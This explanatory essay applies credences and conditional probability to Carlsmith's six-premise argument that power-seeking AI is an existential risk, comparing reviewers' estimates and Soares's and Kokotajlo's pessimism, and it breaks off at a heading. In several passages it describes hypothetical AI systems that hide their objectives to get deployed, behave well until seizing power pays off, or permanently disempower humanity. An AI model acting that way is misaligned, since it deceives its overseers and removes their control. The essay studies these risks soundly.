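# Assigning probabilities to the premises of AI risk arguments, and what incentives to build capable AI add

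## What it means to give a step in an AI risk argument a probability

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe usually have several steps: developers build very capable systems, some of those systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and people fail to stop them in time. Researchers and forecasters have assigned a probability to each step and multiplied these probabilities to estimate the overall risk. Their estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

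In the much-discussed paper *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), divided the argument for that risk into six premises and gave a probability for each. All six must hold for this argument to establish its conclusion.

### Degrees of belief

The probability given to a step in an AI risk argument is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds, and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. These probabilities can't be frequencies, because nobody has observed many civilisations build advanced AI and counted how many survived.

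Bets offer a rough way to measure a credence. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim should be willing to pay $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The test is imperfect, since a person who hates gambling may turn down a good bet, but it shows why credences in a claim and its denial must add up to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would pay $75 for a $100 ticket on the claim and $30 for one on the denial. She would spend $105 and collect exactly $100 whether or not the claim was true, so she would be certain to lose $5.

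Coherence of this sort still allows two people with the same evidence to hold very different credences, if they started with different ones. Some of the disagreement over AI risk probably comes from such differences in starting credences. Philosophers dispute whether anything beyond coherence limits which credences a person may start with.

An argument with several steps also needs conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The probability of A given B is P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided that P(B) is not zero. Orloff and Bloom, in *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of course notes from MIT, use a deck of cards. The first card drawn is a spade with probability 13/52. Once a spade has gone, 12 of the remaining 51 cards are spades, so the probability that the second card is a spade, given that the first was,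 is 12/51. Multiplying the two fractions gives the chance of two spades in a row. The same reasoning for three events gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose Maria will be home for dinner if her meeting ends on time, she catches the 5:40 train and the train runs on schedule. She thinks the meeting has a 0.8 chance of ending on time. If it does, she thinks she has a 0.9 chance of catching the train. If she catches it, she thinks it has a 0.75 chance of running on schedule. Her chance of getting home for dinner this way is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54.

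The 0.9 is her chance of catching the 5:40 if the meeting ends on time. Suppose a late meeting would leave her only a 0.1 chance. Before she knows how the meeting goes, her overall chance of catching the train is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Using 0.74 in the product instead of 0.9 would give 0.44, which counts the risk of a late meeting twice. The 0.54 also covers only one route to dinner, so her chance of getting there is higher if a colleague might drive her home.

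### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system has three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. It need not be better at everything, and a group of smaller systems working together can qualify.
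- **Agentic planning.** It has objectives, uses models of the world to work out plans for reaching them, and then acts on those plans.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its models of the world are good enough to show, fairly accurately, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and over its surroundings. Roughly, the system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could.

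AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is a planner by this definition. It lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board.

In plain words, and with the condition each one carries, the premises are that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Given 1, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
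3. Given 1 and 2, it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Given 1 to 3, some deployed APS systems will in fact meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended ways, and the effects will be large: say, more than $1 trillion of damage in total, in 2021 dollars.
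5. Given 1 to 4, this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. Given 1 to 5, that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In premise 2, the incentives premise, "incentives" has a broader sense than it might seem. In Carlsmith's example, if people pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make tables is out of flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would be just as happy with a fireproof one. So the premise can hold even if no customer wants a strategically aware AI, as long as the efficient ways of making useful AI tend to produce one.

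Premises 3 and 4 concern misaligned behaviour, which Carlsmith defines as unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price behaves in an unintended way, but it isn't misaligned, because its objective was still the one its designers wanted. Carlsmith compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. Misaligned power-seeking is an AI gaining or keeping power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives. The trillion-dollar damage threshold in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but damage on that scale is still far from the end of human control.

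Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so could a future in which people survive but have permanently lost any say in what happens. Premise 6 is separate from premise 5 because someone might accept that AI systems will take over and still expect them to build a good future.

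Carlsmith chose 2070 as the deadline because he and many of his readers, or their children, can expect to live to see whether the claims are true. The main arguments don't depend on the date, but a later deadline would raise his probability estimates.

The conditions affect the probabilities here as they did in Maria's journey. An appendix to the report shortens the argument by leaving out the incentives premise, and there Carlsmith gives the alignment premise a slightly lower probability because, without strong incentives, fewer misaligned systems would look worth deploying. Premise 5 takes more imagination, because a person who doubts premises 1 to 4 has to set those doubts aside and imagine a world where misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world the safeguards have plainly failed, which is a bad sign, but many frightened people now have a reason to act.

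Multiplying six probabilities also makes the total very sensitive to how people tend to score each premise. Giving every premise even odds, which might seem noncommittal, produces a total of 1.6%, while giving each one 0.9 produces 53%. Some writers suspect that long lists of steps push totals down for this reason, and they call the alleged error the multiple-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market, and he asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". He gave them anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" is even less clear about what an author believes and harder to disagree with. He also treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of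 scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

### Checking a forecaster

Even if a credence is only a report of what somebody believes, we can judge the credences in ordinary forecasts by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% come true. Checking this takes many forecasts, because no single outcome can show that a 70% forecast was wrong.

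Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful, though. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) proposed a score for weather forecasts that also depends on how well the forecaster tells rainy days from dry ones. Today the Brier score is usually the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version counted rain and no-rain separately, so his figures are twice the modern ones.

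Brier's example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who said 30% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the wet occasions from the dry ones. On the modern scale, they would score 0.49 on each wet occasion and 0.09 on each dry one, for an average of 0.21. Someone who said 0% every time, because dry weather was more common, would be right seven times out of ten and would score 0.30. The forecaster in Brier's table, who varied the probability, scored 0.095.

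Little of this applies to a catastrophe by 2070. It happens once or not at all, so nobody can group it with similar events and count how many occur. The result comes decades after the forecast, too late for the forecaster to learn from it. The Brier score also barely separates one low forecast from another. If no catastrophe happens by 2070, a forecast of 5% will score 0.0025 and a forecast of one in a million will score almost zero. Both scores are excellent, though the forecasts differ by a factor of 50,000.

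*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. Forecasters had often stated their claims too vaguely to judge, and even precise claims could be hard to check for lack of information. Very few studies could show what had made a forecast accurate, and it was unclear how closely the old exercises resembled modern ones. Open Philanthropy, for which Muehlhauser did the work, planned to keep making numerical long-range forecasts about its own work in the hope of eventually learning from them. That approach is sensible but slow. In the meantime, a reader can judge a probability for 2070 only by the reasons behind it and by its author's record on shorter-term questions that have been resolved.

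### How evidence should move a credence

Updating a credence on new evidence is easiest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and a credence of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

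Orloff and Bloom (2022) work through a medical test example in *Bayesian Updating*. A disease affects 0.5% of people, so a randomly chosen person has odds of 1 to 199 of having it before the test. The test comes back positive for 99% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 99/2, or 49.5. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 49.5 to 199, about 1 to 4, so a person who tests positive has a probability of only roughly 20% of having the disease, even though the result is strong evidence for it.

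If the patient's symptoms had already put the chance at one half, the same positive result would have raised it to 98%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach very different probabilities, because they started with different ones. This also happens in arguments about AI, and when it does, repeating the evidence won't settle the disagreement.

Evidence that is equally likely whether a premise is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's probability for that premise. A new model passing a hard engineering exam supports premise 1 if that result is more likely in a world heading for APS systems by 2070 than in one that isn't. The same result may be almost no evidence about premise 3. Several pieces of evidence can each multiply the odds by their own likelihood ratio, but only if they are independent of each other both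 when the premise is assumed true and when it is assumed false. Ten news stories about the same laboratory demonstration are not independent, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

### Overconfidence in both directions

A forecaster is overconfident when her probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. People mostly use the word for someone too sure that a thing will happen, as when the events she puts at 99% happen only 90% of the time. But she is also overconfident if the events she puts at 1% happen 10% of the time. Brier had both errors in mind when he wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, is "fooling nobody but himself".

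A one-off event has no frequency to compare a credence with, so overconfidence has to mean a credence more extreme than the evidence supports. Someone who starts at even odds needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 99%. To reach one in a million, they need evidence about a million times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. Carlsmith makes a similar point about his first premise. He could imagine going somewhat below his own figure, but anything under about 10% struck him as "weirdly confident", and he denied that the difficulty of forecasting is a reason to assume the probability is very low.

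It can be reasonable to start below even odds. A given lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, and it isn't arrogant to say so. Detailed stories about the world decades from now have a poor record, which may justify starting low, and Carlsmith admits to a background sense that visions of the future "of this type" generally turn out wrong. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how low to start.

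Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Carlsmith gave most of the premises middling credences, multiplied them, and got a risk of several percent. Nate Soares is among those who think catastrophe is likely, because they think many different routes lead to it. According to the Alignment Newsletter, he also expects powerful AI significantly sooner than Carlsmith did. Other forecasters and sceptics think the risk is very low, and some think it is so low that it hardly deserves attention beside more familiar dangers. Some critics object to assigning a probability at all, because they think nobody has enough evidence to give one that anyone should use.

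## The view that multiplying the premises gives a risk of several percent

In April 2021, Carlsmith assigned a credence to each of his six premises and multiplied the credences to get about 5%. Each credence below is conditional on the premises above it being true, and the last column shows the running product.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems, at a feasible cost, by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
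| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Misaligned power-seeking does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last column gives about a one in seven chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, though most of those cases stop short of catastrophe. A reader who was sure that APS systems are coming, but agreed with the other estimates, would put the risk of catastrophe at about 8%.

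### His reasons for each figure

The 65% on premise 1 is mostly Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he didn't defend at length, though he cited other people's estimates. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had a model that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning, and it gave more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first artificial general intelligence was 2038. In a 2017 survey, AI experts' median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%, depending on the wording, yet they gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by the same year. Carlsmith thought these answers were too inconsistent to rely on much. All of these forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to the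 probability of premise 1 now.

He gave premise 2 a probability of 80% because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be necessary, or at least very helpful, for many of the tasks people want AI to do. Most of the other 20% is the chance that collections of specialised tools will do those tasks just as well.

He found premise 3 harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build an APS system that would never seek power in any situation. Developers train a machine-learning system by selecting for good performance on something they can measure, and they don't directly control or understand the objectives it ends up with. But the premise covers only the situations a system would actually meet in use, which makes the developers' job easier. They can limit what the system can do and where they use it, and training hard against any power-seeking they observe might help a lot.

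He also wasn't sure how often a dangerous system would look attractive enough to deploy, and settled on 40%. A system might look attractive because it hid its objectives, but it would have to care about what happens after deployment, stand to gain enough from it, and get past people looking for such deception. Without successful deception, he expected ordinary testing to expose many of the problems. But a company could overestimate its control of a very profitable system, or deploy it knowing the risk because its rivals were doing the same.

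The figure goes back up to 65% for premise 4 because it assumes that premises 2 and 3 are true, in which case people are probably building systems that would seek power, and somebody is tempted to use them. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to go ahead and others to feel pressure to follow, and the world's record on climate change made him pessimistic about an international agreement to stop them. But he also expected a good number of warning shots, visible but limited failures that alert people before a larger one, and premise 4 can only be true if people fail to respond to them adequately. The systems might also be too limited to do a trillion dollars of damage, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that large.

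Carlsmith gives premise 5 only 40% because the damage in premise 4 falls so far short of disempowerment. He lists what a system would need to get from one to the other, including money, computing power, ways to avoid detection, and hacking skills good enough to beat the defences of its time. He also thinks people have some record of backing away from dangerous technology. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries like the US, and he thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more spread and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than there was.

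He worried that the failures might continue even after people had noticed them. If safer systems cost more or do less, cautious developers will be at a disadvantage. A system with long-term objectives might also behave well for years after deployment, until seizing power was worth the risk.

Carlsmith said he hadn't thought about premise 6 very much. He doesn't believe one possible objection to it, that any sufficiently intelligent being will come to see what is right and act on it. If you program an AI to try to lose at chess, he argues, making it more intelligent won't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. He found some other grounds for optimism harder to assess, including the idea that intelligent agents might have game-theoretic reasons to cooperate, and left 5% for all of them together.

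### How far the total moves

Carlsmith checked the 5% by putting in low-end and then high-end estimates for the premises, and the total varied from about 1% to about 40%. The inputs don't have to be extreme to cover that range. Six premises at 61% each multiply to about 5%, six at 46% to about 1%, and six at 86% to about 40%. Drawing the credences at random gave a narrower spread of totals, but he noted that this misses some of the correlations between them. A person who is too hopeful about one premise is probably too hopeful about others. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

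He also rewrote the argument with three premises, in case the number of steps was affecting the answer. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to the alignment premise, and 20% to deployed misaligned systems then disempowering people on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, or about 5% again. The total should be at least as high as the longer version's 5.1%, because the shorter version leaves out the incentives premise and so covers every scenario in the longer one and some others. The gap is trivial for estimates this rough, but it shows that he didn't compute one version from the other.

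The positively worded versions are a weaker test. The short one gives a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, a 42% chance that people can but safe ones aren't much harder to build, and an 18% chance that safe ones are much harder to build but the unsafe ones don't cause a catastrophe. These add up to about a 95% chance of no catastrophe. Every input is 100% minus the corresponding figure in the negative version, so the two had to agree. Carlsmith doubted that any of these rewordings did much to remove bias, because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

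Because the product is only a lower bound, Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, somebody might deploy a power-seeking system by accident, even though deploying it never looked attractive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. He thought the premises covered most of what worried him, and that he would feel much less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of them was false. His figures exclude the risk of people using obedient AI to do terrible things.

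### Why he used numbers anyway

He gave probabilities despite this instability because he wanted to be clearer than a phrase like "significant risk" allows, and because he thought nobody can really avoid making bets about the future. A government that ignores AI risk is acting as if the risk is small, whether or not any official has written down a probability. He also thought forecasters could do better than "brute agnosticism".

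Splitting the estimate into six premises also shows where two people disagree. But Carlsmith worded the premises loosely enough that two people can assign a probability to the same premise while interpreting it differently. He thought the overall probability was less ambiguous. He took the worry about the multiple-stage fallacy seriously, but pointed out that a single direct estimate can hide how many separate things have to happen, and that some outcomes really do require many things to happen.

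He had two other doubts about the argument as a whole. The first was that it describes "a very specific way things could go". He was happy to forecast that the economy will be bigger or the climate hotter, but stories this detailed often go wrong in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. The second was that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were involved because the issue worried them. The same was true of him, since he had chosen to work on existential risk and to write the report.

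Carlsmith tried to build both doubts into his credences, though he called the attempt hazy. Someone who thinks the story is too specific therefore can't just lower the 5% to correct for that, because the figure already includes part of the correction, and there is no way to tell how large that part is.

### His estimate since 2021

In a note added in May 2022, about a year after publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to above 10% without giving new credences for the premises. The changes needn't have been dramatic, since raising both of the 40% credences to 57% would bring the total just past 10%. But readers can't tell which credences he changed, or why, so the new estimate is harder to critique than the old one.

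Carlsmith went further when he left Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote that the technology these companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. This estimate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, since it has no 2070 deadline and he didn't tie it to the six premises.

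This time he gave a reason for his growing pessimism. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent AI safe, and he wasn't impressed with it. Either people get lucky and the problem needs no big, rapid advance in scientific understanding, or they have to get weaker AI systems to make that advance for them. Those systems would have faults and might work against their users, who would find the results increasingly hard to check. All of this would happen under heavy commercial and geopolitical pressure. These concerns seem to amount to a higher credence in premises 3 and 4 of the 2021 argument.

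The November 2025 figure appears to be Carlsmith's latest public total. His later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, uses extinction risks of 50%, 60% and 10% as inputs to a simple model of a race between two countries. He chose these numbers to show when each country would prefer to slow down, not to update his total.

### What the invited reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the draft report and score its premises. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith 2021) contains the reviews whose authors agreed to publication, and Carlsmith added two more in 2022 and 2023. Four of the reviewers, Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, are academic philosophers. Most of the others work on AI or on forecasting it. The first anonymous reviewer is a software engineer on an AI research team,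 and the second is an academic computer scientist.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment | 4. Damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | – | – | above 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
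| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
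| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | – | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a probability for every premise. Soares used his own three-step version of the argument, which had no separate probability for incentives. Wallace gave no number for premise 6. The second anonymous reviewer gave none for premise 3, gave only bounds for most of the others, and may have misread premise 6.

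The reviewers gave their own overall figures, which need not equal the product of their credences. Kokotajlo's six credences, for instance, multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He was one of the reviewers who worried that multiplying the probabilities of many stages underestimates the risk.

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. The median is a little under 3%, so Carlsmith's 5% was not an outlier among the reviewers his employer had invited. Superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records on short-range questions, later scored the same premises and got a lower total, 1%. The twelve invited reviewers aren't a representative sample, so the table is more useful for seeing where they disagree.

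Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's estimates differ by less than a factor of five on every premise, but the products of their estimates differ by a factor of 84. The estimates differ by a factor of 4.8 on disempowerment, 3.1 on feasibility, and between 1.1 and 2 on each of the other four premises. Aschenbrenner expected a misaligned system to be fairly easy to correct in most cases, because it would face other AI systems, good cybersecurity and limits on its computing power. Kokotajlo thought that a lot of this kind of optimism depends on warning shots, and that the world could fail to get suitable ones in many ways.

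The same comparison can cover all nine complete sets of scores at once. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum. Each premise's share of the spread is then the covariance of its log probability with the sum, divided by the variance of the sum.

| Premise | Share of the spread, all nine | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 1% | 20% |
| 2. Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| 3. Alignment | 48% | 25% |
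| 4. Damage | 6% | 17% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| 6. Catastrophe | under 1% | 11% |

Alignment and disempowerment account for about 84% of the spread when Thorstad is in the group, mostly because of his estimates. His product is roughly 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and those two premises alone account for a factor of 32,000. He had asked for a better positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the leading defences of the claim and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for AI risk. This is a serious objection to premise 3, but a credence of 0.1% also requires strong positive evidence that power-seeking won't be a problem.

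Without him, the disagreement is much more evenly spread. Alignment and disempowerment still account for the most, about a quarter each, but feasibility and damage aren't far behind. The sample is so small that the exact shares don't mean much.

Reviewers can also reach similar totals for opposite reasons. Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both arrived at 2%. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. If they are feasible, his figures imply a 17% chance that they disempower humanity, about double Carlsmith's 8%. The anonymous reviewer was 90% confident that APS systems would be feasible and thought safe ones would probably be much harder to build, but put only a 10% chance on a trillion dollars of damage. The reviewer expected warning shots to prompt a good response, and thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading because far fewer people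 will be able to build APS systems than to emit carbon. Several more years of rapid AI progress should change Wallace's total a great deal but barely affect the anonymous reviewer's.

The eleven reviewers who scored the incentives premise separately gave it probabilities from 20% to 90%. The median was 80%, the same as Carlsmith's estimate, and only Thorstad gave a probability below 50%.

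## The view that catastrophe is likely because many routes lead to it

Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo gave the highest totals of Carlsmith's reviewers, above 77% and 65%. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s. Kokotajlo later led the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how superintelligence might arrive. Both think people could fail to prevent catastrophe in many ways.

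Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, assigned probabilities to the three-premise version of the argument in Carlsmith's appendix. He gave 85% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, 95% to the alignment premise if they do, and 95% to deployed misaligned systems causing an existential catastrophe if both earlier premises hold. The product is 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Most of the gap comes from the second and third premises. If APS systems are feasible by 2070, the chance of catastrophe is 90% on Soares's figures and 7% on Carlsmith's.

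Soares left 23 percentage points for other outcomes, and 15 of those come from the chance that APS systems take longer than he expected. He would give people much better odds if the technology arrived after 2070. He also thought his estimate of 77% was a bit low, partly because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. Carlsmith doubted that such cases add much to the probability, since nearly every story of AI catastrophe involves a hard alignment problem and strong incentives to build the systems. So the claim that many routes lead to disaster depends mostly on how many ways people can fail when the premises are true.

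Some of the gap may come from different definitions. Soares replaced the APS system with his own idea of a dangerous AI, one that can reason deeply enough to design, say, nanomachines that kill everyone. That makes the last step easier to believe, but it should also make the first step harder to believe. Carlsmith said he was open to betting against 85% for a system that powerful by 2070.

### Why Soares expects people to fail

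Soares thinks his estimate holds even if alignment isn't extraordinarily hard, as long as solving it takes longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. He compared the hope that alignment will be easy with the hope that new code will have no bugs. Carlsmith expected years of work with increasingly capable systems, during which researchers could study the real problem and get help from weaker AI. If he is right, a moderately hard problem may be solvable.

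Soares also expected people to deploy systems that look plainly unsafe. In one of his examples, developers find an AI drawing up plans to kill all humans and retrain it until the plans stop appearing, which only hides the problem. In another, a foreign government already has a copy of the code, and the team decides that its own deployment would be less risky. Carlsmith found the second example easy to imagine, but he thought literal plans to kill everyone would cause much more alarm than Soares allowed for.

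Carlsmith's optimism depended partly on warning shots, and Soares doubted that the world would get useful ones. He thought only systems within a narrow band of capability could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, and he expected progress to jump over that band. He didn't think that what a mind can achieve rises smoothly with the quality of its thinking. He wrote that he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Carlsmith replied that aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet at first and improved gradually. But he was sympathetic enough to consider raising his credence in premise 5, because a system that can do a trillion dollars of damage may usually be able to do far more.

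Soares expected people to waste any warning shot. He called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research, which studies pathogens by altering them in ways that can make them more dangerous. He expected enormous businesses to defend AI, whereas only a few academics defend gain-of-function research. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling, though he thought the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents was evidence against it. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it, the response could include research bans and even threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought it unlikely that a disaster would fall within so narrow a range.

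Failures so far have been much too small to test the claim about the narrow band, but they offer weak evidence about how people respond. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that the leading companies were still developing AI at full speed that September while asking for regulation or a global pause. That fits Soares's expectations, although a trillion-dollar disaster might change more minds.

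### What survival would take

In Carlsmith's positively worded argument, people survive if any one premise is false. Soares objected that survival may need many things to go right. His example had three requirements: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that handles the problem competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these weren't his own numbers.

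Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, gave a fuller list and put the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes above 90%. In shortened form, his conditions for survival are:

1. There is a way to use the first AI systems that people can align to prevent anyone from destroying the world with a later one.
2. At least one leading developer knows of this plan and accepts it.
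3. That developer has time to carry it out, because it is years ahead or because its rivals are cautious too.
4. Governments don't get in the way.
5. Alignment researchers work closely with the people building the system and notice every lethal problem in time to solve it.
6. Their results build on one another, or they have a lot of time.
7. They can do much of the work before a dangerous system exists to study, or the world waits for them to finish.
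8. The developer can tell a real solution from a fake one under intense pressure.
9. Staff who see danger signs have enough influence to be heard.
10. The team doesn't split up or leak its methods.

Soares called this a toy model and gave no probability for each item. Multiplying ten probabilities would be misleading anyway, because the conditions are correlated. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all ten is 11%. Suppose instead that there is a 70% chance that the world is competent, and that each condition has a 95% chance of being met if it is and a 45% chance if it isn't. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all ten rises to 42%.

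Some conditions can also substitute for others. A reliable alignment method that is easy to adopt would make it less important for rivals to be cautious or for managers to listen to worried staff. Carlsmith made a similar point about the three-part example: people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If the three requirements are independent, exactly one of them is missing 45% of the time. If people have a 30% chance of surviving in those cases, their overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 36%.

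Soares accepted both points. He wrote that the chance of survival is greater than the product, and that a good enough technical solution might make up for bad teams or poor global coordination. But he thought general competence was the main thing connecting the conditions, and that the world had shown very little of it. In the ten-condition example, reducing the chance of a competent world from 70% to 10% reduces the chance of meeting every condition to 6%. The length of the list therefore matters less than it seems to, and someone who expects governments and companies to handle AI well can read all ten conditions and remain fairly optimistic.

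Meeting one condition can also make another less likely to be met. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the example of restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted parties. This could prevent some disasters, but it could also make a dangerous concentration of power more likely. If a good future requires avoiding both, its probability may be lower than the product of the separate probabilities of avoiding each.

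### Kokotajlo's reasons

Kokotajlo differs most from Carlsmith on alignment (75% against Carlsmith's 40%) and disempowerment (95% against 40%). Changing only those two figures raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 23%. According to Carlsmith's summary of the reviews, Kokotajlo was pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond, and thought disempowerment was very likely once AI had caused failures on the scale of premise 4.

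He also expected APS systems much sooner than Carlsmith did. In their discussion under the published reviews, he gave about a 50% chance of them by 2030, while Carlsmith gave 20%. Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that the ideas of 2020 would be enough to build transformative AI with a trillion times more computing power. He argued that anyone who says 80% should give at least 40% to a million times being enough, because nobody can distinguish that finely between two such outlandish scenarios. He expected developers to reach about a million times within a decade. Carlsmith broadly accepted the step from 80% to 40%, but he gave only 65% to a trillion times being enough, so he could consistently give a lower probability for 2030.

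Early arrival also raises the probabilities of the later premises. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo is much less pessimistic about superintelligence if people develop it after 2030. A forecaster who comes to expect arrival a decade later should therefore reconsider the other premises, since people would have more time to work on alignment and institutions.

Kokotajlo also argued that even people who disagree with the pessimists should defer to them a little. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimists are right, and the pessimists put the risk at 90%, that alone contributes 18 percentage points to their estimate. This is a good argument against estimates far below 1%. It doesn't support anything like 65% unless the person already trusts the pessimists a great deal, and optimists deserve some deference too.

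### The 2025 book

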